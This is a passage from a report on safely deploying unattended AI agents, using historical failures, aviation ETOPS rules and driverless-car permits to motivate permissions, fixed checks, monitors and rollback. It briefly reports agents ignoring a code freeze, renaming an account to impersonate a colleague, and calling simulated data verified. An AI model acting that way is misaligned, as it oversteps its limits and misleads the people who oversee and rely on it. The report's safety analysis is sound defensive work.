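A correction to an agent's model or software can reach every customer in a day, whereas each steamboat needed its own new pump. But fast repairs help only after someone has found the cause. AECL modified its machines after an early overdose, but because it had blamed the wrong part, the change didn't prevent the next one. A mistake in an agent can also reach every customer, and a popular agent has far more users than the Therac-25, of which hospitals had only about a dozen.

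Many of an agent's errors can also be reversed, unlike a radiation overdose, so the historical cases are a poor guide to how much evidence is needed before an agent may pay small refunds. They are more relevant to the small share of actions that nobody can undo, such as disclosing an address.

All four cases were chosen because they are failures, so they can't show how often inventors released a machine on thin evidence and improved it without serious harm. In a partial counterexample from Leveson's paper, Thomas Edison campaigned against high-voltage electricity as a threat to public safety, but it became the normal way to carry power over long distances. Like Watt, Edison sold the lower-risk alternative, so his warnings served his business. Even Watt's warning is open to question. Langlois and colleagues cite an 1832 report that low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure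 ones, although it didn't adjust for how much each type was used.

Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats in 1824, with virtually no information about how engines and boilers worked. The resolution did not pass. Langlois and colleagues report that stagecoaches were probably considerably more dangerous than steamboats, so a ban could have killed travellers by sending them back to the roads. Critics blamed strict rules for Britain's slow progress in electricity compared with the United States, but many British engineers replied that the rules reduced fires and injuries.

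The shop needs to measure how often the agent and the employees who now handle refunds make harmful payments before it can tell whether waiting is the cautious choice. If the employees make two harmful payments per 1,000 requests and the agent makes one, each month of delay causes about ten extra harmful payments. If the agent makes three, each month of delay prevents about ten.

### Failures that recur

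Despite these differences, similar mistakes appear in several of the cases:

| Case | How the test differed from use | Reassuring record | Warning that didn't get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Visual inspection without a pressure test | Many trips without an explosion | Few copies of the Franklin Institute's report |
| Comet | An earlier test had strengthened the fuselage | 18,000 pressure cycles | No clear case |
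| Therac-25 | The old software had run behind hardware interlocks | Safe treatment with the Therac-20 | Overdoses at other hospitals |
| Motor sledges | Norwegian snow caused less friction | A load of 3.2 tons | Skelton's report played down faults |

Unrepresentative tests are the most consistent problem. All four records in the table were accurate, but each came from conditions that hid the fault. The trial of OpenClaw on a small inbox had a similar flaw.

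Personal experience could mislead people as easily as a test could. US Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a steamboat safety bill, remarked that he had travelled widely without meeting an accident. In the 1830s, explosions on the western rivers killed about one person for every four million miles that passengers and crew travelled. A person who travelled 10,000 miles had a 99.8% chance of surviving, so Benton's safe trips were almost no evidence that steamboats were safe. Likewise, a manager who has watched an agent handle a few dozen requests without a failure has little evidence that it is reliable.

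Of the three, only the Therac-25 is a clear case of a maker removing a safeguard because of a good record. Boiler crews overrode their valves to get more work done, and Comet flights resumed because engineers thought they had dealt with the likely causes. Reporting wasn't poor in every case either, since investigators published detailed findings on the Comet and rival manufacturers used them.

A warning can also weaken inside a single organisation, as happened with Scott's sledges. According to Alp, Skelton followed Scott's wishes in writing his report on the first trials. The report was accurate, but it played down the number of separate problems to give a positive impression. Skelton also called metal caps on the ends of the rollers "most important", but there is no record that anyone fitted them. A team that tests an agent and also wants to deploy it may be tempted to play down problems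 in the same way.

As with the agent incidents, a pattern among failures can't prove what caused them. Comparisons between similar machines under different rules are better evidence. The 1838 law required inspections without defining them and had no measurable effect on explosions. Explosions fell sharply after the 1852 law, which made pressure tests and licences compulsory. Regulators of AI agents could similarly distinguish between requiring a safety review and specifying the tests an agent must pass.

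### The case for learning through deployment

The best argument for releasing a technology early is that some knowledge comes only from use. Workshop tests were unlikely to reveal that boats exploded at docks because their pumps had stopped. Hunter credited the progress of steamboat machinery to the many small improvements made by craftsmen, foremen and mechanics, more than to famous inventors. With their help, travel became about four times safer per mile before any effective law existed. If Congress had banned high-pressure boats until scientists fully understood boilers, people would never have gained much of that experience, and the science might have taken longer too, because the accidents prompted the research.

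Developers should be able to learn even faster from AI agents in use. The software can record every step, so investigators don't have to recover wreckage from the seabed, as they did with the Comet. Developers can turn each failure into a new test and run it on every later version. Customers also make requests that no test designer would have thought of. A company that waits a year without running its agent on real requests learns little about such unexpected requests and loses the work the agent could have done in that time.

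This argument holds only if somebody notices each failure, reports it, finds its cause and corrects it before much more harm occurs. The Therac-25 stayed in use throughout the 19 months of overdoses, but hospitals learned little from one another because the reports did not reach them. Engineers did not learn enough from the first Comet accident, near Elba, to prevent the second. Leveson accepts that trial and error is a time-tested way to gain engineering knowledge, but calls it very slow. On the steamboats, the people harmed were often passengers, who had no say in how much risk the owners took.

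Learning through use can also leave more people harmed in total. Between the late 1820s and the years around 1850, each time steamboat traffic doubled, explosions per mile fell by about 30%, but the total number of explosions rose by about 40%. If the refund agent improved at the same rate, it would take ten harmful actions a month at 10,000 requests, 14 at 20,000 and about 20 at 40,000. The shop could keep the total from rising by waiting to double the agent's workload until its measured harm rate had halved, much as regulators have released some technologies in stages.

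## Staged permission for twin-engine aircraft and driverless cars

US aviation authorities let twin-engine airliners fly farther and farther from the nearest airport, and California licenses driverless cars in phases. In both cases, operators had to show that failures were rare and prepare for the ones that would still happen.

### The 60-minute limit

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if that one fails too over an ocean, the crew has nowhere to land. For many years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, generally barred twin-engine airliners from routes that took them more than an hour's flight from a suitable airport. *Airworthiness standards*, the FAA's special conditions for the Boeing 777, attributes this restriction to concern about the reliability of engines and aircraft.

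Later jet engines failed much less often. In 1985 the FAA began to allow certain twin-engine aircraft to fly beyond the limit under a programme called ETOPS (Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes), according to an FAA proposal of 2003. Its guidance allowed 120 minutes at first and 180 minutes from 1988. An airline normally needed about a year of experience at 120 minutes before it could move to 180. In 2007 the FAA turned its guidance into regulations, which also cover airliners with more than two engines (AeroSafety World, 2007).

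The FAA first approves a combination of aircraft and engine, and then each airline that wants to fly it. The combination normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world's fleet. The FAA also limits how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over the latest 12 months. For 120-minute approval, the limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a manufacturer whose engines exceed 0.02 must list corrective actions that would bring the rate down to that level. For 180-minute approval, the limit is 0.02, according to Defense Daily.

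The airline then has to show that it can prevent failures and cope with them. The FAA's guidance for airlines, *AC 120-42B* (2008), covers maintenance, training, flight operations and validation flights, on which the airline demonstrates its procedures. Mechanics check the aircraft before an ETOPS departure. Dispatchers choose diversion airports and confirm that the forecast weather would allow a landing. The FAA can adjust these requirements to the route. On certain 90-minute routes in Micronesia, it waives the check before the return flight but still requires an aircraft approved for 120 minutes.

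FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) also addresses running out of fuel, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure, dangers that have little to do with engine reliability. Even if the engines keep working, a cargo fire is dangerous if the hold's fire suppression runs out before the aircraft can land.

### From one engine shutdown to two

Suppose that each engine shuts down λ times per hour, the flight lasts T hours, and the nearest airport is never more than D hours away. The chance that either engine shuts down during the flight is about 2λT. The other engine then has to run for up to D hours, and the chance that it shuts down in that time is at most about λD. If the two shutdowns are independent, the chance of losing both engines before landing is at most about:

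2λT × λD = 2λ²TD

The table applies this to eight-hour flights. Defense Daily reported around 2000 that the fleet had achieved the lower rate in the last row.

| Diversion limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Flights per single shutdown | Flights per double shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1,250 | 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3,125 | 52 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.01 | 6,250 | 208 million |

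An 18% drop in the engine shutdown rate would have been enough to keep the risk constant when the limit rose from 120 to 180 minutes. The FAA required a 60% drop, so an aircraft at the 180-minute limit is about a quarter as likely to lose both engines as one at the 120-minute limit, even though it flies further from an airport.

Double shutdowns are too rare to test for directly. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen on fewer than one flight in 52 million would take about 156 million flights without one. The 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA asks for amount to fewer than 16,000 eight-hour flights, but they would produce about five single shutdowns at the highest rate allowed for 180-minute approval. The FAA could therefore measure the rate of single shutdowns and use it to calculate the rate of double shutdowns. However, five shutdowns are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.047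 per 1,000 engine-hours, at which double shutdowns would be more than five times as likely as the table suggests. Airlines also have to keep tracking their shutdown rates after approval, which gradually reduces this uncertainty.

#### Keeping the engines independent

The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines. If one shutdown in 1,000 came from such a cause, an aircraft at the 180-minute limit would lose both engines about once in three million flights instead of once in 52 million.

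Maintenance can easily introduce the same fault into every engine. In 1983 mechanics fitted parts without oil seals to all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. The engines leaked oil, and all three stopped before the crew restarted one and landed. The FAA's regulations therefore restrict "dual maintenance", which means working on the same system on both engines during one visit. If an airline can't avoid it, a different mechanic must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise. In either case, someone must test the result.

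Such rules can't remove every shared cause of failure. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost thrust within seconds as it approached Heathrow, because ice had restricted the flow of fuel. Everyone survived the crash landing. Using different mechanics for each engine would not have helped, since both engines drew cold fuel through parts of the same design.

The success of ETOPS doesn't prove that its rules caused the improvement in engines. Manufacturers had commercial reasons to improve reliability anyway, and no comparable fleet flew the same routes without the rules.

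### California's permits for driverless cars

A car can stop at the roadside, so California's permits depend on who is in the car and where it drives rather than on how far it is from help. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require 50,000 miles of testing in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case that covers hardware, software and operations.

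Companies that run driverless taxis need separate authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence that a driverless car rarely injures people. Human drivers in the cities where the driverless-taxi company Waymo operates are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's estimate. A car with the same rate would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with three times that rate would still have a 57% chance. The mileage can expose frequent problems, such as braking for shadows, but the case for commercial service must rely mostly on other evidence.

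#### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all the permits it needed to sell driverless rides in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible response to a minor crash. The maneuver dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and made her injuries worse.

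The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, saying officials had not seen video of the dragging at their first meeting with Cruise. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials what it showed. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024.

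The collision exposed a dangerous response that every Cruise car could repeat, since they ran the same software, although one collision reveals little about a company's overall crash rate. The dispute over the video did separate damage because the DMV relies on companies to report what their cars do. If it can't trust a company's reports, millions of uneventful miles from that company are much weaker evidence.

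### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has by far the largest record of driving without a human driver. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026. The table compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
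| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

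The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Even the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough only if nobody died.

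The comparison has other limits. The average human driver may be drunk, distracted or in an old car, so a fleet could beat the average without matching a sober driver in a new one. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also combines data from all its software versions, so its averages could hide a bad new release. This is a weakness, although Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate is falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as it added cars, just as steamboat explosions rose with traffic.

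#### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, paused the rides in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In August it expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego.

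On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. No one was hurt. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the problem had recurred after Waymo's corrections. The DMV wants evidence that new corrections work before it lifts the ban. Waymo has also suspended freeway service in other states.

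The ban is consistent with Waymo's crash record, which covers different roads. The DMV acted without waiting for a worker's death to appear in the statistics. It withdrew only the permission that the incidents had called into question, and Waymo still serves passengers on surface streets. If the published comparison is right, removing the cars from those streets too would lead to more injuries. At San Francisco's rates, Waymo's 82 million miles in the Bay Area involved about 500 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

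### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but they can send a question to remote staff when a situation is unclear. The staff supply information but do not drive the car, and the arrangement works only if they answer quickly.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from remote staff and wait for a reply before proceeding. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that at about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, replies slowed and some cars sat at junctions. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

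Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they needed outside help in 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes some stops for ordinary traffic.

Help for the emergency services also ran short. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. A stationary Waymo car also blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A comparison of crashes would not include any of this harm.

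Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and kept them as the fleet grew.

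#### How a queue forms

Such a system can fail suddenly, as an example with invented staffing figures shows. Suppose Waymo's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each of 829 cars sends one request an hour, the staff receive about 14 a minute and answer almost at once. If each car instead needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the staff can't keep up. They reach each car only about once every 21 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and then waits for about 16. Doubling the staff would still leave a wait of more than five minutes.

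The average number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a company needs. Independent failures are spread out over time, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. It can also make the people who might help busier with other work.

Waymo has since reduced the number of requests its cars send. Its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to send requests about dark traffic lights. An alarm also alerts the company when such requests surge.

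Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address. San Francisco's officials want compulsory emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The city has the better argument, because Waymo's corrections deal with dark traffic lights, whereas an earthquake could block roads, start fires and cut the phone network at the same time. There had also been an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

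In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), engineering professor Missy Cummings called for rules on remote assistance. California's April regulations set training standards for remote staff, give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency services, and require them to start clearing an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. A company could meet these time limits on an ordinary day but miss them in a citywide emergency, so the DMV would need to test compliance when many cars need remote help at once.

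### What carries over to AI agents

The refund agent's escalations could overload a shop in the same way. If the agent passes 5% of its 10,000 monthly requests to employees, and each takes ten minutes, the employees will spend less than three hours a day on them in total. If the order database fails one morning and the agent passes on everything, the day's 333 requests will take them about 56 hours. The shop has to decide in advance whether customers will wait or the agent will stop accepting requests, rather than let the agent guess.

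The FAA's method of calculating the rate of a rare failure from the measured rate of a more common one could also work for agents. Suppose the refund agent tries to exceed its payment limit on one request in 1,000, and the payment software lets through fewer than one such attempt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an excessive payment gets through less than once in a million requests. The shop can count the agent's attempts in ordinary use and test the software separately with several thousand forbidden payments. But it also has to look for anything that could cause both failures, as the FAA does with maintenance. For example, an agent that can edit the file that stores the limit could cause both failures with one mistake.

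An agent's requests vary far more than flight-hours or miles do, so its past record is weaker evidence of how it will perform. An engine does similar work in every hour of cruise, so 250,000 engine-hours are good evidence about the next thousand. Even miles differ enough that Waymo's record on surface streets didn't predict its trouble on freeways. A shop that lets its refund agent start cancelling orders can't count 3,000 refunds handled without error as evidence about cancellations. Unlike engines, agents also face fraudsters who adapt to their weaknesses.

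Models also change faster than engines. Suppose a shop copies the FAA's 12-month average and allows one harmful action per 1,000 requests. Its agent takes 0.5 per 1,000 for eleven months, and then the vendor supplies a new model that takes five. The average rises only to about 0.9, so the agent stays within the limit while taking harmful actions ten times as often. The shop would have to start a new record with each model. Collecting 3,000 checked requests would take nine days, so if the model changed every month, employees would have to check every action for nearly a third of each month.

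A shop can reduce that burden by asking the vendor to keep the old model available while the shop tests the new one. It can also restrict permissions as narrowly as the DMV did. For example, if a new model mishandles gift-card refunds, the shop can withdraw its permission to issue only those refunds.

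## The operational support an unattended agent needs

A shop can withdraw its agent's permission to refund gift cards only if a separate system enforces permissions. Enforcing permissions this way is one of several safeguards that protect customers from failures. The earlier safeguards can block a harmful action, and the later ones limit the damage, repair it or make a repeat less likely.

### Permissions

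The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The systems the agent connects to should enforce this limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction, as Replit's agent did when Lemkin told it to freeze code changes.

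IMDA also advises giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, and never more authority than the person who authorises it. That limit can still allow too much. Amazon's Kiro had its operator's permissions before the AWS outage, and those were broader than expected. The refund agent needs far less authority than an employee, so its account could be limited to looking up orders and refunding the card used to pay, with staff handling all other payments.

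The Hong Kong company Terminal 3, one of IMDA's case studies, restricts what its payroll agent can do and see. Before each month's run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the hardware. The agent receives reference numbers instead, so a malicious message can't trick it into revealing those details. The case study doesn't include failure rates.

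An agent with permission to issue refunds can still issue a bad one, and its actual permissions may differ from those the company believes it has set. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's account has write access too. They also warn that several agents can do together what none could do alone, for example if one retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. Testers should therefore attempt forbidden actions through the whole system and confirm that each one fails.

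### Fixed checks on each action

A fixed check is a short program that runs after the agent requests an action and before the tool performs it. It reads the request and the current records, then allows the action or rejects it with a reason. It contains no language model, so the same request and records always produce the same decision.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four such checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The airline's software will cancel any booking on request, even when the written policy forbids it. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all five runs on only 8.0% of the tasks. In 78% of failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error, so an operator who relied on error messages would have missed those failures.

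With the checks, the share of successful runs rose to 42.0% and the share of tasks with five successes to 26.0%. A second trial with 15 new runs per task produced almost the same gain in average success. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that trial, and the true gain could be close to zero.

Fixed checks are especially useful against deception. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them did so in at most one of 16. The check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

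The four checks varied greatly in quality:

| Check | Actions rejected | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy allows this cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance and price rules | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation check, although removing it from a set of five checks lowered success by only two points. The baggage check mostly blocked correct actions. A refund check that inaccurate would deny refunds to customers who were owed them, so the shop should run each new check on last month's decisions and count its mistakes before using it.

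The method works only for rules that software can check against the records. A program can confirm that an order is less than 30 days old and hasn't been refunded, but not that a lamp arrived broken. The researchers also wrote the checks with the test tasks in mind, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The extra checks brought no improvement on retail tasks, where the tools already enforced many of the rules.

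When a check crashed, the test software let the action through. That is a poor choice for payments, which the shop should block until someone repairs the check. Blocking an action also doesn't show the agent what to do next. On one task the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. After two or three rejections, the software should pass the case to an employee.

### Separate environments and limits on volume

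Developers need a test environment in which the agent can fail without affecting customers. For the refund agent, this means invented customers, a copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no money. The test accounts should not work on the live system, and the network should block any connection to it, since OpenAI's test agents have reached real organisations. IMDA advises making the test environment as realistic as possible, but warns against prematurely giving agents tools that affect the real world. Faults can go unnoticed in a simplified copy, as they did in Summer Yue's small test inbox.

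Limits on spending and volume reduce the cost of a fault that passes every earlier safeguard. Suppose the shop normally pays 250 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, or $10,000 in total. If a fault made the agent pay the $200 maximum on all 333 of a day's requests, it would pay out $66,600 without a daily limit. A limit of $15,000 a day would stop it after 75 refunds, and a limit of $1,500 an hour would give staff time to notice before most of the $15,000 had gone.

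A payment limit has to apply to totals as well as single payments, or the agent could split one large refund into several small ones. It also has to allow legitimate surges, such as refunds after a product recall. It won't catch a small error that repeats slowly. One wrong $40 refund a day would stay far below any practical limit but cost $14,600 a year.

Limits on time and steps are useful because they can end a run that has stalled. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited for 81 turns. A rule that ended any run without progress would have stopped the waiting, but it wouldn't have restored the account's name.

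### Logs, alerts and independent checks

Many failed runs contain evidence of the mistake well before the end. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and record where each error began. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

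They also judged which controls could have observed and reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A task definition with limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the outside system | 43% |
| A rule for stalled or finished runs | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
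| Human review | 33% |
| Fixed rules applied during the run | 32% |

A single language model made these judgements, and no human raters confirmed them. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, so a separate judge might have read the evidence and still missed the error. The agents answered questions and wrote programs in closed environments, where limits on real payments would rarely have mattered. The ranking therefore supports trying an independent judge on refunds, but it gives little support for dropping permissions or fixed checks.

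An independent judge also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a monitor can't always be right if two different situations leave the same record. For example, the entry "refund paid" looks the same in the agent's log whether the bank paid the right person, the wrong person or nobody. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to compare the log with its payment records every day.

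The log should record every tool call and the versions of the model, instructions and tools, in a place that the agent can't edit. It should also record faults in the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one system and found that a content filter had crashed the program in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the test software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

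Alerts draw attention to the log, but too many make staff less attentive. Suppose ten of 10,000 monthly requests end in harm, and an alert catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 209 alerts a month, 200 of them false. After weeks of seven alerts a day, nearly all mistaken, an employee could easily dismiss a real one. Alerts for rare and specific events, such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool, would be easier to take seriously.

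#### What happens after detection

Something flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. The usual response was a new plan or another attempt based on the same false belief, so the agent soon got stuck again. An alert should therefore pause the case and send it to someone with the facts and authority to correct the error.

### Escalation to a person

A person who takes over a case needs the original request, the relevant records and enough time. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short but clear about the risk, and blocking the action if nobody is available to approve it. The business also needs spare staff for days when many cases need help at once, as the queue of stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco showed.

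Automation takes away operators' routine practice and leaves them the hardest exceptions, as Li and colleagues summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Even a well-staffed rota has this problem. An employee who settles 50 refunds a day learns what fraud looks like and which couriers break lamps. After the agent has done that work for a year, the same employee may be asked to judge only the strangest cases, at short notice and out of practice. The shop can preserve some of that skill by still giving employees ordinary requests.

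Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert for mistakes as the agent improves. An employee who checks 100 of its proposals every working day sees one harmful proposal a day if one in 100 is harmful, one about every two weeks if the rate is one in 1,000, and one about every five months if it is one in 10,000. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research on automation in which people who monitor a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to automatic approval. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands found the same decline within a single session.

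#### Measuring whether reviewers are reviewing

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that the agent is very good. Planted errors can help show which is true. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If an employee catches all of 30 planted refunds, the shop can be 95% confident that the employee would catch at least 90% of similar ones. The estimate will be too high if employees learn to recognise the planted cases, and they might reasonably object if managers used the results to punish them.

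Hsu and colleagues propose classifying an agent by how its reviewers behave. In tier T2 of their scale, a person approves every material action. In T3, a person helps when the agent asks, and in T4, the agent acts alone within limits that software enforces. A T2 agent counts as T3 if the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything without thought. They add that a T4 agent with a well-tested way of failing safely may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

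#### Where to put the checks

On a long job, the operator also has to decide when a person should check the agent's work. Li and colleagues calculate the longest stretch between checks as L = ln(τ) / ln(p), rounded down, where p is the chance of getting each step right and τ is the lowest acceptable chance of an error-free stretch. If p is 95% and τ is 50%, the agent can take 13 steps between checks.

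More checks aren't always better. In one example of a 100-step job, each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it. The chance that at least one of eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%, compared with 1.0% for a single check at the end. The main reason to check earlier is that some steps can't wait until the end of the job. For refunds, the check belongs immediately before the money is sent.

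### Agents as first responders to outages

Some engineers would put the agent on call instead of a person. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, argues that agents can now do most of the work of responding to outages. The agent would investigate each alert, fix what it can and call a person only for new problems, with the evidence already gathered. People would sleep better because they would be called less often, and common faults would be fixed sooner.

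Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will often succeed, but worries about an outage that an agent can't handle and doesn't realise it can't. The agent's repairs would make the outage worse before any engineer joined. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself, which may still be making more changes. Hochstein expects better models to make this harder, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human. This is a prediction, which he supports mainly with the Hugging Face attack and aircraft accidents involving complex control systems.

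As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 outages a year and engineers take 45 minutes to end each one, or 75 hours in total. An agent ends 90 of them in five minutes each, which takes 7.5 hours. The agent then reduces total downtime only if the other ten last less than 6 hours 45 minutes on average. Even if Tane is right that total downtime falls, Hochstein could still be right about the worst outage of the year, and one very long outage may cost a company more than many short ones.

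The company can get much of the benefit with less of the risk by letting the agent investigate at once with read-only access, but limiting its repairs to a short list of reversible actions, such as restarting a server. If the first repair doesn't work within a few minutes, the software should call an engineer and withdraw the agent's power to make changes. Because a timer triggers the call, it doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own limits.

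### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A dependable way to stop an agent acts on something the agent doesn't control. For example, a shop can revoke its agent's account in the payment software, which blocks new payments even if the agent keeps running. The shop then has to cancel any payments still in the queue and revoke the accounts of any other agents the first one started. Employees should practise this at night and at weekends, and whoever is on duty should be allowed to do it without asking a manager.

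An agent also needs a safe state to stop in, where the system can wait without causing further harm. This is simple for refunds, because requests can stay in a queue while the system tells customers about the delay. An agent halfway through moving a database has no such easy stopping point, so its operator has to design one in advance.

After an agent is stopped, its errors need to be repaired. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls rollback especially critical where no person checks an action before it takes effect. Rollback restores data from before the error, but the agent may then make the same error again. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule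 for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

A restored agent can also repeat a payment, because restoring it erases its memory of the payment but not the bank's record. Payment systems usually prevent duplicates by giving each request a unique key and refusing to process the same key twice. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the second request may differ from the first and have a different key. The shop's payment software can avoid this by creating the key from the order and item numbers rather than from the agent's text.

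Reversing a wrong payment takes a second transaction, and the recipient may already have spent the money. The shop should therefore rehearse and time a complete repair, from finding the affected customers to returning their money. Backups need testing too, because one that nobody has restored is weak evidence that the data can be recovered.

### Incident reports and retesting

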